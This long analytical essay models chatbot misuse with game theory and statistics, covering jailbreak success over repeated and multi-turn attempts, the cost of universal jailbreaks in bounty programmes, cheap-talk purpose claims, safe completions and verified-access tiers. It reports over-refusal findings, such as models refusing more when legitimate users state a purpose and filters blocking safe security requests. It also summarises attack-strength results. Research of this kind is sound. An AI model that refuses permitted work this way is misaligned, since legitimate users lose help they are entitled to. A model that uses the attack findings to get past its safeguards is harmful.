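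Halder and colleagues found slow, power-law growth when they simply sampled many replies from open models. With a stronger attack, growth became much faster in a small Llama model but stayed close to the power law in a more capable OpenAI model. They take this to mean that the shape of the growth depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, challenges both parts of this account. In Biroli's model, every request has a barrier that an attempt must get over, and the barrier heights roughly follow a bell curve. Very few requests are then almost unbreakable, fewer than a Beta distribution would imply. As a result, the exponent rises slowly with the number of attempts instead of staying fixed, and success comes somewhat faster than a power law fitted to the early attempts would predict.

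Biroli argues that the exponential phase may be an artefact of small test sets. Once the chatbot has complied with nearly all of a few hundred requests, the curve mostly reflects the hardest one, and survival for a single request falls exponentially. A longer list would include harder requests and so delay this phase. If Halder and colleagues are right about a minimum chance of failure, a longer list should make little difference. Repeating the measurements with much larger sets of requests would therefore be a fair test of the two explanations.

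Biroli's model has an impressive prediction in its favour. Fitted to at most 100 variations of each request, it predicted success rates for up to 10,000. The fitted values also show how much models can differ in spread. For one seven-billion-parameter model, a request that was one standard deviation harder than the typical one was about six times less likely to give way on each try. For a three-billion-parameter model from the same family, it was less than twice as unlikely. (Biroli tuned the strength of the attacks for each model, so the overall success rates can't be compared in this way.)

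The dispute matters to a provider mainly when the provider extrapolates from its tests. A provider that tests 100 tries per request and fits a power law may underestimate what a misuser could achieve with 10,000. The dispute hardly matters over the first few dozen tries. It also concerns only tries that ignore earlier replies, and Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that use them.

### A conversation as a tree of moves

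When a user builds on earlier replies, the provider's reply affects the next attempt as well as the current one. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, represent this as a game tree, a diagram in which each branch is a possible move, with an attacker and a defender taking turns. The defender can accept a request, reject it or redirect the conversation to something safer. The game ends in a safe exchange, a block or a jailbreak. A jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, and any other ending gives both of them 0.

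One solves such a game by working backwards from the end, choosing the best move at each point given what will follow. Han and Zhu's example has two opening requests. The first is harmless; the defender answers it and the game ends safely. The second asks for something forbidden under a pretext. If the defender accepts, it loses 1 at once, and if it rejects, the game ends with a payoff of 0.

If the defender redirects, nothing bad happens yet. But the attacker can now frame a follow-up around the safer material the defender has just offered, and if the defender accepts that follow-up, it loses 1. Working backwards shows that redirecting can be worse than rejecting because it gives the attacker a better position to continue from, even though the two look equally safe when judged by the current reply alone.

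Han and Zhu also distinguish between a refusal that is secure and one that was lucky. They average the attacker's success over small variations of the refused request. If many variations would have worked, they call the defender's state "fragile safety". If almost none would, the attacker has nothing to gain by trying similar requests, and the position is a local equilibrium. The more tries the attacker will make, the lower the average has to be. For example, to keep the chance of success within 20 independent tries below 10%, it must be under about 0.5%.

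These payoffs make the game zero-sum, which leaves out legitimate users. Answering the harmless question earns the defender 0, the same as rejecting it, so a provider with these payoffs would lose nothing by switching the chatbot off. Measures of safety increasingly include both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for instance, introduces an index of how well models balance the two.

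Adding legitimate users changes the conclusion about redirection. A redirection is a partial answer, so the earlier limit on partial answers applies. If a redirection is worth half as much as a full answer to a legitimate user, redirecting flagged requests is better than rejecting them as long as it raises a misuser's eventual chance of success by less than about 1.3 percentage points.

In Han and Zhu's tree, a rejection ends the game, but a real misuser can reword the request or start again. The better reply therefore depends on how much the misuser's chance of success on the next try differs between a rejection and a redirection. If the chance is 5% after a rejection and 6% after a redirection, the provider should redirect. If the redirection raises it to 8%, the provider should reject. Nobody seems to have measured this difference directly, though providers could do so by giving the two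 kinds of reply to comparable requests and comparing the results of the next attempts.

### What happens in long conversations

Experiments show that the history of a conversation matters. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one of two forbidden requests, and a separate classifier judged every reply. The table gives the share it judged safe.

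| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These shares fell by about half within six replies and kept falling, though more slowly. If the replies had been independent draws with constant odds, the shares would have stayed near their starting level. One reason for the decline may be that a model tends to keep giving unsafe replies after its first. The table counts every reply at a given point, including those in conversations that already contained an unsafe reply, so it doesn't show how soon the first unsafe reply came.

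Salmani and Lewis also found that the classifier increasingly judged the simulated user's messages to be safe as the conversations went on. The models' replies got worse anyway, so the cause wasn't simply that the user became more blatant. The researchers suggest that earlier requests and partial concessions stay in the conversation and influence what the model writes next. They also note that a mild-sounding message can still pursue a harmful aim, in which case the pressure may not have eased.

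These models were fairly small and ran without a provider's filters, and two requests are limited evidence. The medical request was for specialised advice that the researchers thought a chatbot should leave to professionals. Many legitimate users ask for such advice, and a useful answer to one who persisted would count here as a safety failure. The weapons results are better evidence about misuse, and they showed a somewhat smaller decline.

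Commercial models don't all follow the same pattern. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares 15 closed models on single messages and on longer conversations. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in the subject. In the longer conversations, the success rate of attacks rose from 2.2% to 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.7% to 24.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. By the retry formula, about five and ten independent tries, respectively, would produce these increases. But attacks on all three Amazon Nova models succeeded less often in conversations than on single messages. Extra tries can't reduce the chance of at least one success, so the two tests must have differed in more than the number of tries.

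Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed attacks that unfold over several messages and ran controlled experiments on some of them. Success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the harmful aim across the conversation than on matched increases in the number of queries or the amount of text. A provider that only counts attempts may therefore miss the most capable misusers, who need fewer attempts.

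Li and colleagues also point out that the aim of some attacks becomes visible only over a whole session, or even several sessions. In the running example, the worst case would be misusers whose individual messages look exactly like those of legitimate users. The filter would then flag 5% of both types. If the provider kept answering everything the filter let through, 95 misusers would succeed and its total would be −9,595. A flag would carry no information, because the chance of misuse would be 1% with or without one. A better threshold wouldn't help, because the filter would be checking too little of the exchange.

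### The price of a universal jailbreak

A universal jailbreak, which works across many forbidden requests, is the most valuable discovery for a misuser who needs many answers. Tests of how long experts take to find one roughly measure *c*/*p*, the expected total effort needed to succeed, without separate estimates of the effort per try and the chance that a try works.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run such tests with leading AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological misuse. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the second's, about 40 times as long. If an expert's time is worth, say, $200 an hour, the cost rose from about $33 to more than $1,400.

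The comparison mixes two kinds of effort, though. The testers used an already public vulnerability against the first system but had to develop a new attack for the second, so some of the increase may reflect that difference. Once somebody publishes a new jailbreak, the next person may again need only minutes, until the provider fixes the vulnerability. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the second one. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

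Most of the improvement has come in areas where companies made a special effort. In his conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team at AISI does this work, says that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Greater capability alone did not make models much harder to break. In data from a public competition, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness.

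A misuser will look for the cheapest provider whose model is good enough. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports testing four leading models under the same conditions on help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for far less. The higher cost of jailbreaking the stricter providers' models therefore matters most for help that only the strongest models can give.

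In the first test that *Constitutional Classifiers* describes, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get past Anthropic's prototype filters and obtain detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and nobody found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much compute to be practical.

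Anthropic then built a version that refused ordinary conversations at a rate only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unprotected model, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. When it opened this version to the public for a week, the 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a clear universal jailbreak.

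Anthropic didn't change the filter during the week, so it was a clean test of a fixed policy. Participants had an automatic grader that showed them how well each attempt had worked, which a real misuser wouldn't have. In normal operation, the company could have investigated repeat offenders and patched the filter.

The two results are consistent with equally breakable filters, so they don't show that the first was unbreakable or that the second was weak. One success among 339 people is a rate of about 0.3% per person. At that rate, there was still a 58% chance that none of the 183 people who tested the first filter would break it. The first filter may well have been stronger, since it refused more requests of every kind, but the absence of a universal jailbreak isn't strong evidence of that.

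The newer filters that Cunningham and colleagues describe went through a similar programme. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The last column of the table includes any correct refusals as well as false ones, so it is an upper limit on false refusals.

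| Filter design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, requests and replies read separately | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final design | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

About 1,736 hours of attempts against the final design uncovered one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got detailed answers to all eight questions. The final design also used less than a twentieth of the extra compute that the earlier design needed.

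In this comparison, the final design refused about a third less traffic than the earlier one. The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement because the 0.38% came from an older study. The final design refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones. The difference between 0.036% and 0.050% is 1,400 refusals in ten million requests.

The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities. If attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding no more than one at that rate. One tester's attempts tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The questions and rewards also changed between tests.

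The outcome also depends on who does the testing. No participant in the reward programme found a jailbreak that made the two-stage design answer every question in full, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort.

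## Stated purposes as signals

A user can give a reason for a request, such as "I am a nurse" or "this is for a novel". The provider usually can't check the reason. By Bayes' rule, such a claim should lower the provider's estimate of the chance of misuse only if legitimate users are more likely to make it than misusers are.

### Signals that cost something

In signalling, someone who knows their own type moves first and does or says something that may reveal it. The standard model comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in the model can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. A less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more productive one is worth 2. Education doesn't raise productivity, but each unit costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker, who finds studying easier, only 0.5.

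Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs the more productive worker 0.75 and the less productive worker 1.5, so only the more productive worker does it. Game theorists call this a separating outcome, because workers' actions reveal their type. If employers asked for only 0.8 units, both types would qualify and employers couldn't tell them apart, which is a pooling outcome.

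A signal separates a chatbot's legitimate users from its misusers if it takes legitimate users less effort than the answer is worth to them and takes misusers more effort than it is worth to them. In Spence's model, both types of worker gain the same amount by qualifying, so a modest difference in effort is enough. Chatbot users can differ far more in what they stand to gain. If an answer is worth ten minutes of effort to a student and a hundred to a misuser, the signal has to take the student less than ten minutes and the misuser more than a hundred. Typing "I am a nurse" takes either of them a few seconds, so it doesn't separate them. A nursing licence that the provider has checked would come closer, because a nurse already has one and a poisoner would have to steal or forge it.

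### Talk that costs nothing

A claim is cheap talk if it costs the same to make whether it is true or false and nobody can check it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes cheap talk, which is free and commits the speaker to nothing, from signalling, which is credible because it is costly.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed when cheap talk can be informative in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). *Information Bargaining* (2025) sets out the order of play in their model. The sender learns something the receiver can't see and sends a message. The receiver then takes whatever action looks best given the message. Both players' payoffs depend on the facts and the action, but not directly on the message.

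Suppose users' expertise is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chatbot wants to pitch each answer at the user's level, and every user wants it pitched 0.1 higher. If the chatbot took precise claims at face value, everyone would overstate their expertise. The chatbot can still trust a rough claim to be a beginner or an expert. Users below 0.3 say they are beginners and get an answer pitched at 0.15, and the rest say they are experts and get one pitched at 0.65. A user at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two answers, and everyone else does better by telling the truth. If users wanted answers pitched 0.25 or more above their level, the chatbot couldn't trust even these rough claims.

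Misuse is a harder case because both types of user want the same thing, a full answer. Suppose the provider answers people who claim to be nurses more often than people who don't. Both types then do better by claiming to be nurses. Once they all do, the chance of misuse is the same among self-described nurses as among users in general. The claim therefore carries no information in equilibrium, and the provider has no reason to treat people who make it differently.

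In what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, the receiver ignores every message. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) discusses an example by the economist Joseph Farrell called the "I Can't Tell You" game. One type of sender wants to identify itself but can't do so credibly, because the other type always imitates it. Legitimate users are in the same position when a chatbot refuses them.

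### How many misusers have to stay silent

In the running example without a filter, each of the 10,000 borderline requests has a 1% chance of coming from a misuser, and the provider should answer only if that chance is below 1/201. A claim lowers the chance enough if legitimate users are at least 2.02 times as likely as misusers to make it. The table assumes that all 9,900 legitimate users make the claim and that the provider answers everyone who does.

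| Misusers who make the claim | Chance that a claimant is a misuser | Provider's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9,900 |
| 20 | 0.20% | 5,900 |
| 49 | 0.49% | 100 |
| 50 | 0.50% | −100 |
| 100 | 1% | −10,100 |

If every legitimate user states their purpose, the claim is useful only while fewer than half of the misusers make it too. If only half of the legitimate users state their purpose, that limit falls to a quarter.

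A policy of believing users' stated purposes loses its value as misusers learn to claim legitimate ones. Suppose 10% of misusers do this at first, and a tenth of the rest start each week. In the sixth week, the policy starts to do more harm than good, and the provider has to stop believing legitimate users too.

With a filter, the claim is even less useful. Unflagged users don't need it, since the provider answers them anyway. The filter flags 495 legitimate users and 95 misusers, so the provider benefits from believing the claim only if at most two of those misusers think of making it.

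Misusers can imitate legitimate requests. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that attacks resembling ordinary requests generally got past a filter more often than attacks with obvious signs of manipulation. They then wrote a filter to recognise one kind of disguise, and it blocked most of those attacks. Because this filter treats ordinary-looking details as suspicious, a provider would most need to know how many legitimate requests it would block, but the researchers didn't measure this.

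### What claims do to refusal rates

Real models don't simply ignore claims. Several measurements from 2026 found that an innocent explanation made refusals more likely.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate. The models, from 2024, refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation (for example, by saying that the user was on the defending team) and 11.6% of the others. Students may have been more likely to mention authorisation when a request was sensitive, so the researchers also rewrote refused requests without the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

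That result is weaker than it looks. The overall rates imply that only about 135 requests contained such a claim, so the fall amounts to roughly 11 refusals. Some of the fall may also be due to chance, because a model that refuses a request once may answer it on a second try.

The effect also appears in a more controlled experiment. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) put harmless questions on sensitive subjects to four small open models, with and without an opening line in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or counsel to a supreme court. The claims made refusals 2 to 20 times as common in three of the models. In two models, they caused more refusals than an explicit attempt to override the model's restrictions. The fourth model hardly ever refused, with or without a claim.

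The researchers also asked the models for key information from real Swiss court judgments. Llama 3.1 refused requests for 18.8% of the English passages without the supreme-court claim and 69% with it. Two of the other models refused almost nothing either way.

Larger and newer models vary too. For *CyberDualEval* (2026), Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues had security experts rate how much a correct answer to each request would help an attacker, and divided the requests into safe and risky ones. They then added one of four explanations to a sample of 50 tasks, such as a lab assignment or a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a client's system). Three of the five models' responses barely changed. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request and helped with fewer safe ones. When the explanation was a lab assignment, the share of safe requests it helped with fell from 53.4%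 to 37%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra reacted in the opposite way. The lab assignment cut its refusals of risky requests from 54.5% to 20.8% and left its help with safe ones unchanged. A misuser would therefore gain a lot by pretending to be a student, while a real student with a safe question would gain nothing. (The ratings concern the request and not the user, so some people with risky requests would be legitimate testers.)

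Appearing to be a doctor does seem to help users get fuller medical advice. For *IatroBench* (2026), Gringras wrote pairs of similar cases, one as a patient's question and one as a doctor's consultation. In a detailed check of eight pairs on five models, responses to the doctor's version included 82% of the recommended steps likely to trigger a model's caution, compared with 68.9% for the patient's version. For other recommended steps, the difference was under two percentage points. The gap doesn't reflect the credential alone, because the doctor's version also used different language, changed some clinical details and implied that a professional would supervise the patient.

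The reason a user gives can also matter less than what they ask for. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reports an experiment that gave eight models edited requests. Stating the user's motive raised the refusal rate from 55% to 63%, and spelling out which facts the user wanted to conceal raised it from 49% to 65%. Replacing a stated goal of misleading people with one of improving the document lowered the rate only from 44.2% to 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

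Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim might backfire because it marks the request as sensitive, or because the model has learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. Greater suspicion would be justified if misusers explained themselves more often than legitimate users. For example, if 60% of misusers and 20% of legitimate users claimed a credential, a claim would raise the chance of misuse from 1% to 2.9%.

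Suspicion of stated purposes can also sustain itself. Once legitimate users notice that explaining their purpose leads to refusals, they stop doing it, and a larger share of the remaining explanations comes from misusers. But models from the same period react so differently to explanations that many of these effects are probably accidents of training. Users who want to be open about their purpose can't tell in advance whether that will help.

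### What could make a claim informative

The babbling result assumes that lying carries no penalty in itself. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009), the economist Navin Kartik assumes instead that people dislike lying, and dislike it more the further they depart from the truth. People in his model still exaggerate, but listeners allow for this and learn something from what they hear.

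In the running example, however, more than half of the misusers would have to give up the answer rather than lie for it. People planning serious harm seem unlikely to be so scrupulous, especially when talking to software. An aversion to lying is more useful when the lie would gain them little. If lying bothers a misuser as much as losing a tenth of a full answer's value, they will lie for a full answer but not for a partial one worth a twentieth as much.

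False claims also leave a record that later claims can contradict. Someone who claims to be a nurse on Monday, a novelist on Tuesday and a vaccine researcher on Wednesday becomes harder to believe. But some nurses write novels, families share accounts, and a legitimate user may invent a credential after being wrongly refused. Suppose everyone makes a claim, and contradictions expose 40 of the 100 misusers and 5% of the legitimate users. The chance of misuse among users with consistent stories is still 0.63%, which is too high for the chatbot to answer them. Contradictions would have to expose at least 53 misusers before it could, and a misuser can avoid them by telling the same lie every time or opening a new account.

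AI agents, which carry out tasks such as running programs, can sometimes check the facts around a user's claim. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), Jones, Dziemian and colleagues argue that an agent can't reliably verify a user's authorisation, so it should inspect the target system before deciding whether to help attack it. They tested eight models on realistic websites for services such as healthcare and government, which they thought an agent should always refuse to attack. The agent examined the site and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

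A stated purpose can be useful even if the provider doesn't believe it, because it can narrow the answer. A novelist needs to know how a poisoning looks to the people in the room, but not the dose. A nurse may need the warning signs and the treatment. Someone who lies about their purpose to misuse the chatbot then gets an answer designed for somebody else. This restores some of the common interest that makes cheap talk work in Crawford and Sobel's model, since different users now want different answers.

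The provider should still assume that misusers will claim whichever purpose gets them the most useful answer. Suppose 5% of 9,900 legitimate users say they are novelists, and all 100 misusers say so too. The answer meant for novelists then goes to 495 legitimate users and 100 misusers, so it does more good than harm only if the harm per misuser is less than about five times the benefit per novelist. The provider should therefore answer more carefully when few legitimate users share the stated purpose.

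Xu and colleagues asked 95 people whether a chatbot should respond to seven requests with plausible innocent reasons. They told the respondents that refusing could turn away normal users and that answering could help malicious ones.

| Request | Should answer | Should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| How scammers obtain personal information, to prevent a leak | 56.9% | 14.7% |
| Common scams, to find out whether the user's parents fell for one | 53.7% | 13.7% |
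| Gaslighting tactics, to recognise emotional manipulation | 49.5% | 12.6% |
| How a burglar in the news carried out the crime | 47.4% | 23.1% |
| How hackers in the news broke into a website | 23.2% | 34.7% |
| How someone made a bomb in a school laboratory | 12.6% | 66.3% |
| Which pornographic sites to block for a child | 9.5% | 72.6% |

The remaining respondents were neutral or unsure. A good purpose clearly wasn't enough to persuade them. Protecting a child is as respectable as protecting one's parents, but the user protecting a child asks for a list of pornographic sites, while the user protecting their parents asks for signs of fraud. Respondents may have cared more about what the answer would contain than about why the user wanted it.

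In a separate question, 63 respondents (66.3%) said a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. The match with the figure for the bomb question is a coincidence. The sample is so small that the margin of error is almost ten percentage points, even if the respondents were typical users. The question covered all their past use, so the result is compatible with a low rate of false refusals. Someone with a 5% chance of a false refusal on each borderline request would have about a 66% chance of at least one after 21 requests.

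### One answer for every type

If the provider can't tell the types apart, it can look for the answer that does best across all of them. For a chance of misuse *p*, that is the answer with the highest value of (1 − *p*)*b* − *pd*, where *b* is its benefit to a legitimate user and *d* is the harm a misuser would do with it. Suppose a general explanation is worth half as much as a full answer to a legitimate user and does a harm of 1 in a misuser's hands. These are the totals for the 10,000 borderline requests without a filter:

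| Reply to everyone | Benefit to a legitimate user | Harm by a misuser | Provider's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 200 | −10,100 |
| General explanation | 0.5 | 1 | 4,850 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The general explanation is the best option even though the provider learns nothing about who is asking. With the filter, giving flagged users the general explanation instead of a refusal raises the total from 8,405 to about 8,558. Zheng and colleagues found that users also prefer partial answers to refusals.

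OpenAI applies this idea in safe completions, its training method for partial answers, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Each reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A detailed but dangerous answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.18, while a safe general answer with *h* = 0.5 and *s* = 1 gets 0.5. A refusal can also score well if it points the user to something helpful.

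Unlike the provider's payoff in the game, this reward doesn't contain *p*, so the chance of misuse affects it only through the written policy that determines what counts as safe. The reward also has a minimum of 0, which a catastrophic answer and a safe but useless one both receive, even though the provider's payoffs for them differ by 200 points in the running example. The training therefore depends on the policy being strict enough about severe harm and on the model finding a safe reply that earns more than 0.

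To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The company also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, an older model trained to comply or refuse. Human reviewers judged replies to 2,000 real prompts related to illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives these results:

| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
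|---|---|---|
| Test version, comply or refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Test version, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, comply or refuse | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. GPT-5 Thinking's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of its unsafe replies could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

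Comparing the two test versions gives better evidence than comparing GPT-5 Thinking with o3, because GPT-5 Thinking was also a more capable model. The safe-completion version produced slightly more unsafe replies to openly malicious requests, although OpenAI thinks the additional ones were probably less harmful. In the biology tests, the two versions were about equally safe, but the safe-completion version was more helpful. OpenAI's automatic graders scored helpfulness only for replies they had judged safe, so the helpfulness scores cover somewhat different sets of replies for each model. The tests also graded single replies, not whole sessions.

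Safe completions still take a stated purpose into account if it is harmful. When a user clearly says they want to cause harm, OpenAI's policy is to refuse even general information that the model could otherwise give. It is reasonable to believe such a user, because few people would gain by falsely claiming a harmful purpose. But someone who plans misuse can avoid this refusal by not stating their purpose.

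A filter can also prevent the model from giving even a partial answer. In the main CyberDualEval tests, five of seven commercial models refused every request to demonstrate a software flaw, including requests for 157 demonstrations that the experts considered of limited use to an attacker. Of the seven models' 5,614 refusals, 99.5% came from the providers' filters or from switches to another model. Training a model to write better partial answers does not affect requests that are blocked or sent to another model.

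Professionals who need the missing details lose most from partial answers. OpenAI's example is a technical question about setting off fireworks. The older model answered it in full but refused a more suspicious wording of the same question. GPT-5 withheld the figures and suggested consulting professional standards and the manufacturer's data. A licensed technician would probably have those already, but one without them could not get the figures by mentioning the licence, because someone planning misuse could claim to have one too.

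## Verified access as screening

A provider that doubts a user's claim to be a technician can ask for a licence. It can give everyone restricted access by default and offer a less restricted tier to users who meet a requirement, such as showing a government ID or proving where they work. Users then decide whether the tier is worth the effort of qualifying. This is screening, in which the uninformed party moves first and offers options that lead different types of users to choose differently.

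### How a menu sorts people

*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), by the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, gives the standard model of screening. Insurers in the model can't tell careful customers from careless ones, so they offer everyone a choice of policies. Suppose an accident costs 10,000, and the chance of having one is 10% for a careful driver and 30% for a careless one. Drivers can choose between a policy that costs 3,000 and covers the whole loss and one that costs 200 and covers only 2,000 of it.

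On average, a careful driver is 2,000 better off with the small policy. A careless driver is only 400 better off with it on average, and has a 30% chance of having to pay another 8,000. Careless drivers who would pay 400 to avoid that risk buy full cover and careful drivers buy the small policy, so each driver's choice shows whether they are careful or careless.

Careful drivers are worse off because of this sorting. Full cover for them would cost an insurer 1,000, and they would gladly pay that. But an insurer that offered full cover at that price would also attract careless drivers and lose money. Careless drivers get the same policy they would get if insurers could tell who they were.

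### Who joins and who stays out

A chatbot provider has two tools that the insurers in this model lack, because it can check what applicants submit and penalise them later. Let *v* be what the freer tier is worth to a legitimate user, over and above the default, and *c* what verification costs them in time, money and privacy. Let *V* and *C* be the same quantities for a misuser, *q* the chance that the provider catches a misuser in the tier, and *F* the penalty. The menu sorts users if both of these conditions hold:

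- Legitimate users join: *v* > *c*.
- Misusers stay out: *V* < *C* + *qF*.

Suppose the tier is worth 50 to a legitimate user who pays 5 to verify, and 200 to a misuser who pays 20 and faces a penalty of 1,000 if caught. The legitimate user joins, and the misuser stays out if 200 is less than 20 + 1,000*q*, where *q* is the chance of being caught. That chance must therefore exceed 18%. This assumes that misusers get the full value of the tier before being caught. If those who are caught get nothing useful first, the chance only has to exceed 15%.

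The result depends heavily on the penalty. If the provider can only close the account, and that amounts to a penalty of 100, even certain detection won't keep the misuser out. A penalty of 1,000 has to come from elsewhere, such as from prosecution or a ruined career, which requires someone to know who the misuser is. An identity check can therefore deter misusers even though it is easy to pass.

A misuser who values the tier at 2,000 would join even if they were sure to be caught. But *V* includes only what the tier adds to the default. Someone who could jailbreak the default with an effort worth 150 gains at most 150 by joining, so a 13% chance of being caught would deter them. Better safeguards on the default make the tier more attractive to misusers, so the provider has to guard the tier better too.

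### OpenAI's tiers

The longest-running menu of this kind is OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity, where defenders often need the same help as attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, with identity checks for people doing high-risk security work and an invitation-only scheme for those who needed more permissive models. In April the company added higher tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to refuse fewer security requests. Since August the programme has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

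Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan and must pass an identity check run by the company Persona. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check covers a government ID, checks like those banks make on new customers, and signals such as the health of the user's device. OpenAI also considers the intended use, and neither a payment nor a contract guarantees approval. Organisations that want Red need separate approval and stronger verification. Members may not resell access or pass it to customers.

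Individual members must also sign in with a hardware key, a small device whose secret code nobody can copy. OpenAI's August announcement, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), and Biometric Update both say this rule starts on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's later help pages give existing members until 1 October, so the company probably allowed them an extra month. An earlier rule, announced in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), required individuals using the most permissive models to turn on stronger account security from 1 June.

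The identity check connects an account to a person, and the key makes it harder for anyone else to use that account. A misuser who wants to get into a verified member's account now has to steal the device as well as the password. This raises *C* for the misuser much more than it raises *c* for the member.

The tiers differ greatly in what they unlock. OpenAI tested how often its models complete advanced requests, such as developing a working attack on a software flaw:

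| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue adds almost nothing for this kind of work. It is meant for defensive tasks such as analysing malware and checking patches, which the test doesn't cover. But an independent penetration tester who needs the advanced help gains half a percentage point by verifying, and can't apply for the tier that would be useful.

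Blue doesn't loosen the safeguards on Astra. OpenAI rates that model "Critical" for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The second condition gives a reason for this restriction. A more capable model is worth more to a misuser, while an identity check costs them the same as before. If *V* doubles from 200 to 400, the chance of being caught has to rise from 18% to 38%. A provider that can't improve detection that much has to ask for stronger proof.

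### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the version with looser safeguards, which is available only to vetted users through two verification programmes, one for security work and one for the life sciences.

The split matters little for most work. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. It matters more to specialists. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of the September version could look for software vulnerabilities, but the safeguards sent requests for penetration testing, exploit writing, and life sciences research and development to a weaker Opus model.

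Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers for security work, which also loosen the safeguards on recent Opus and Sonnet models:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Two weeks |
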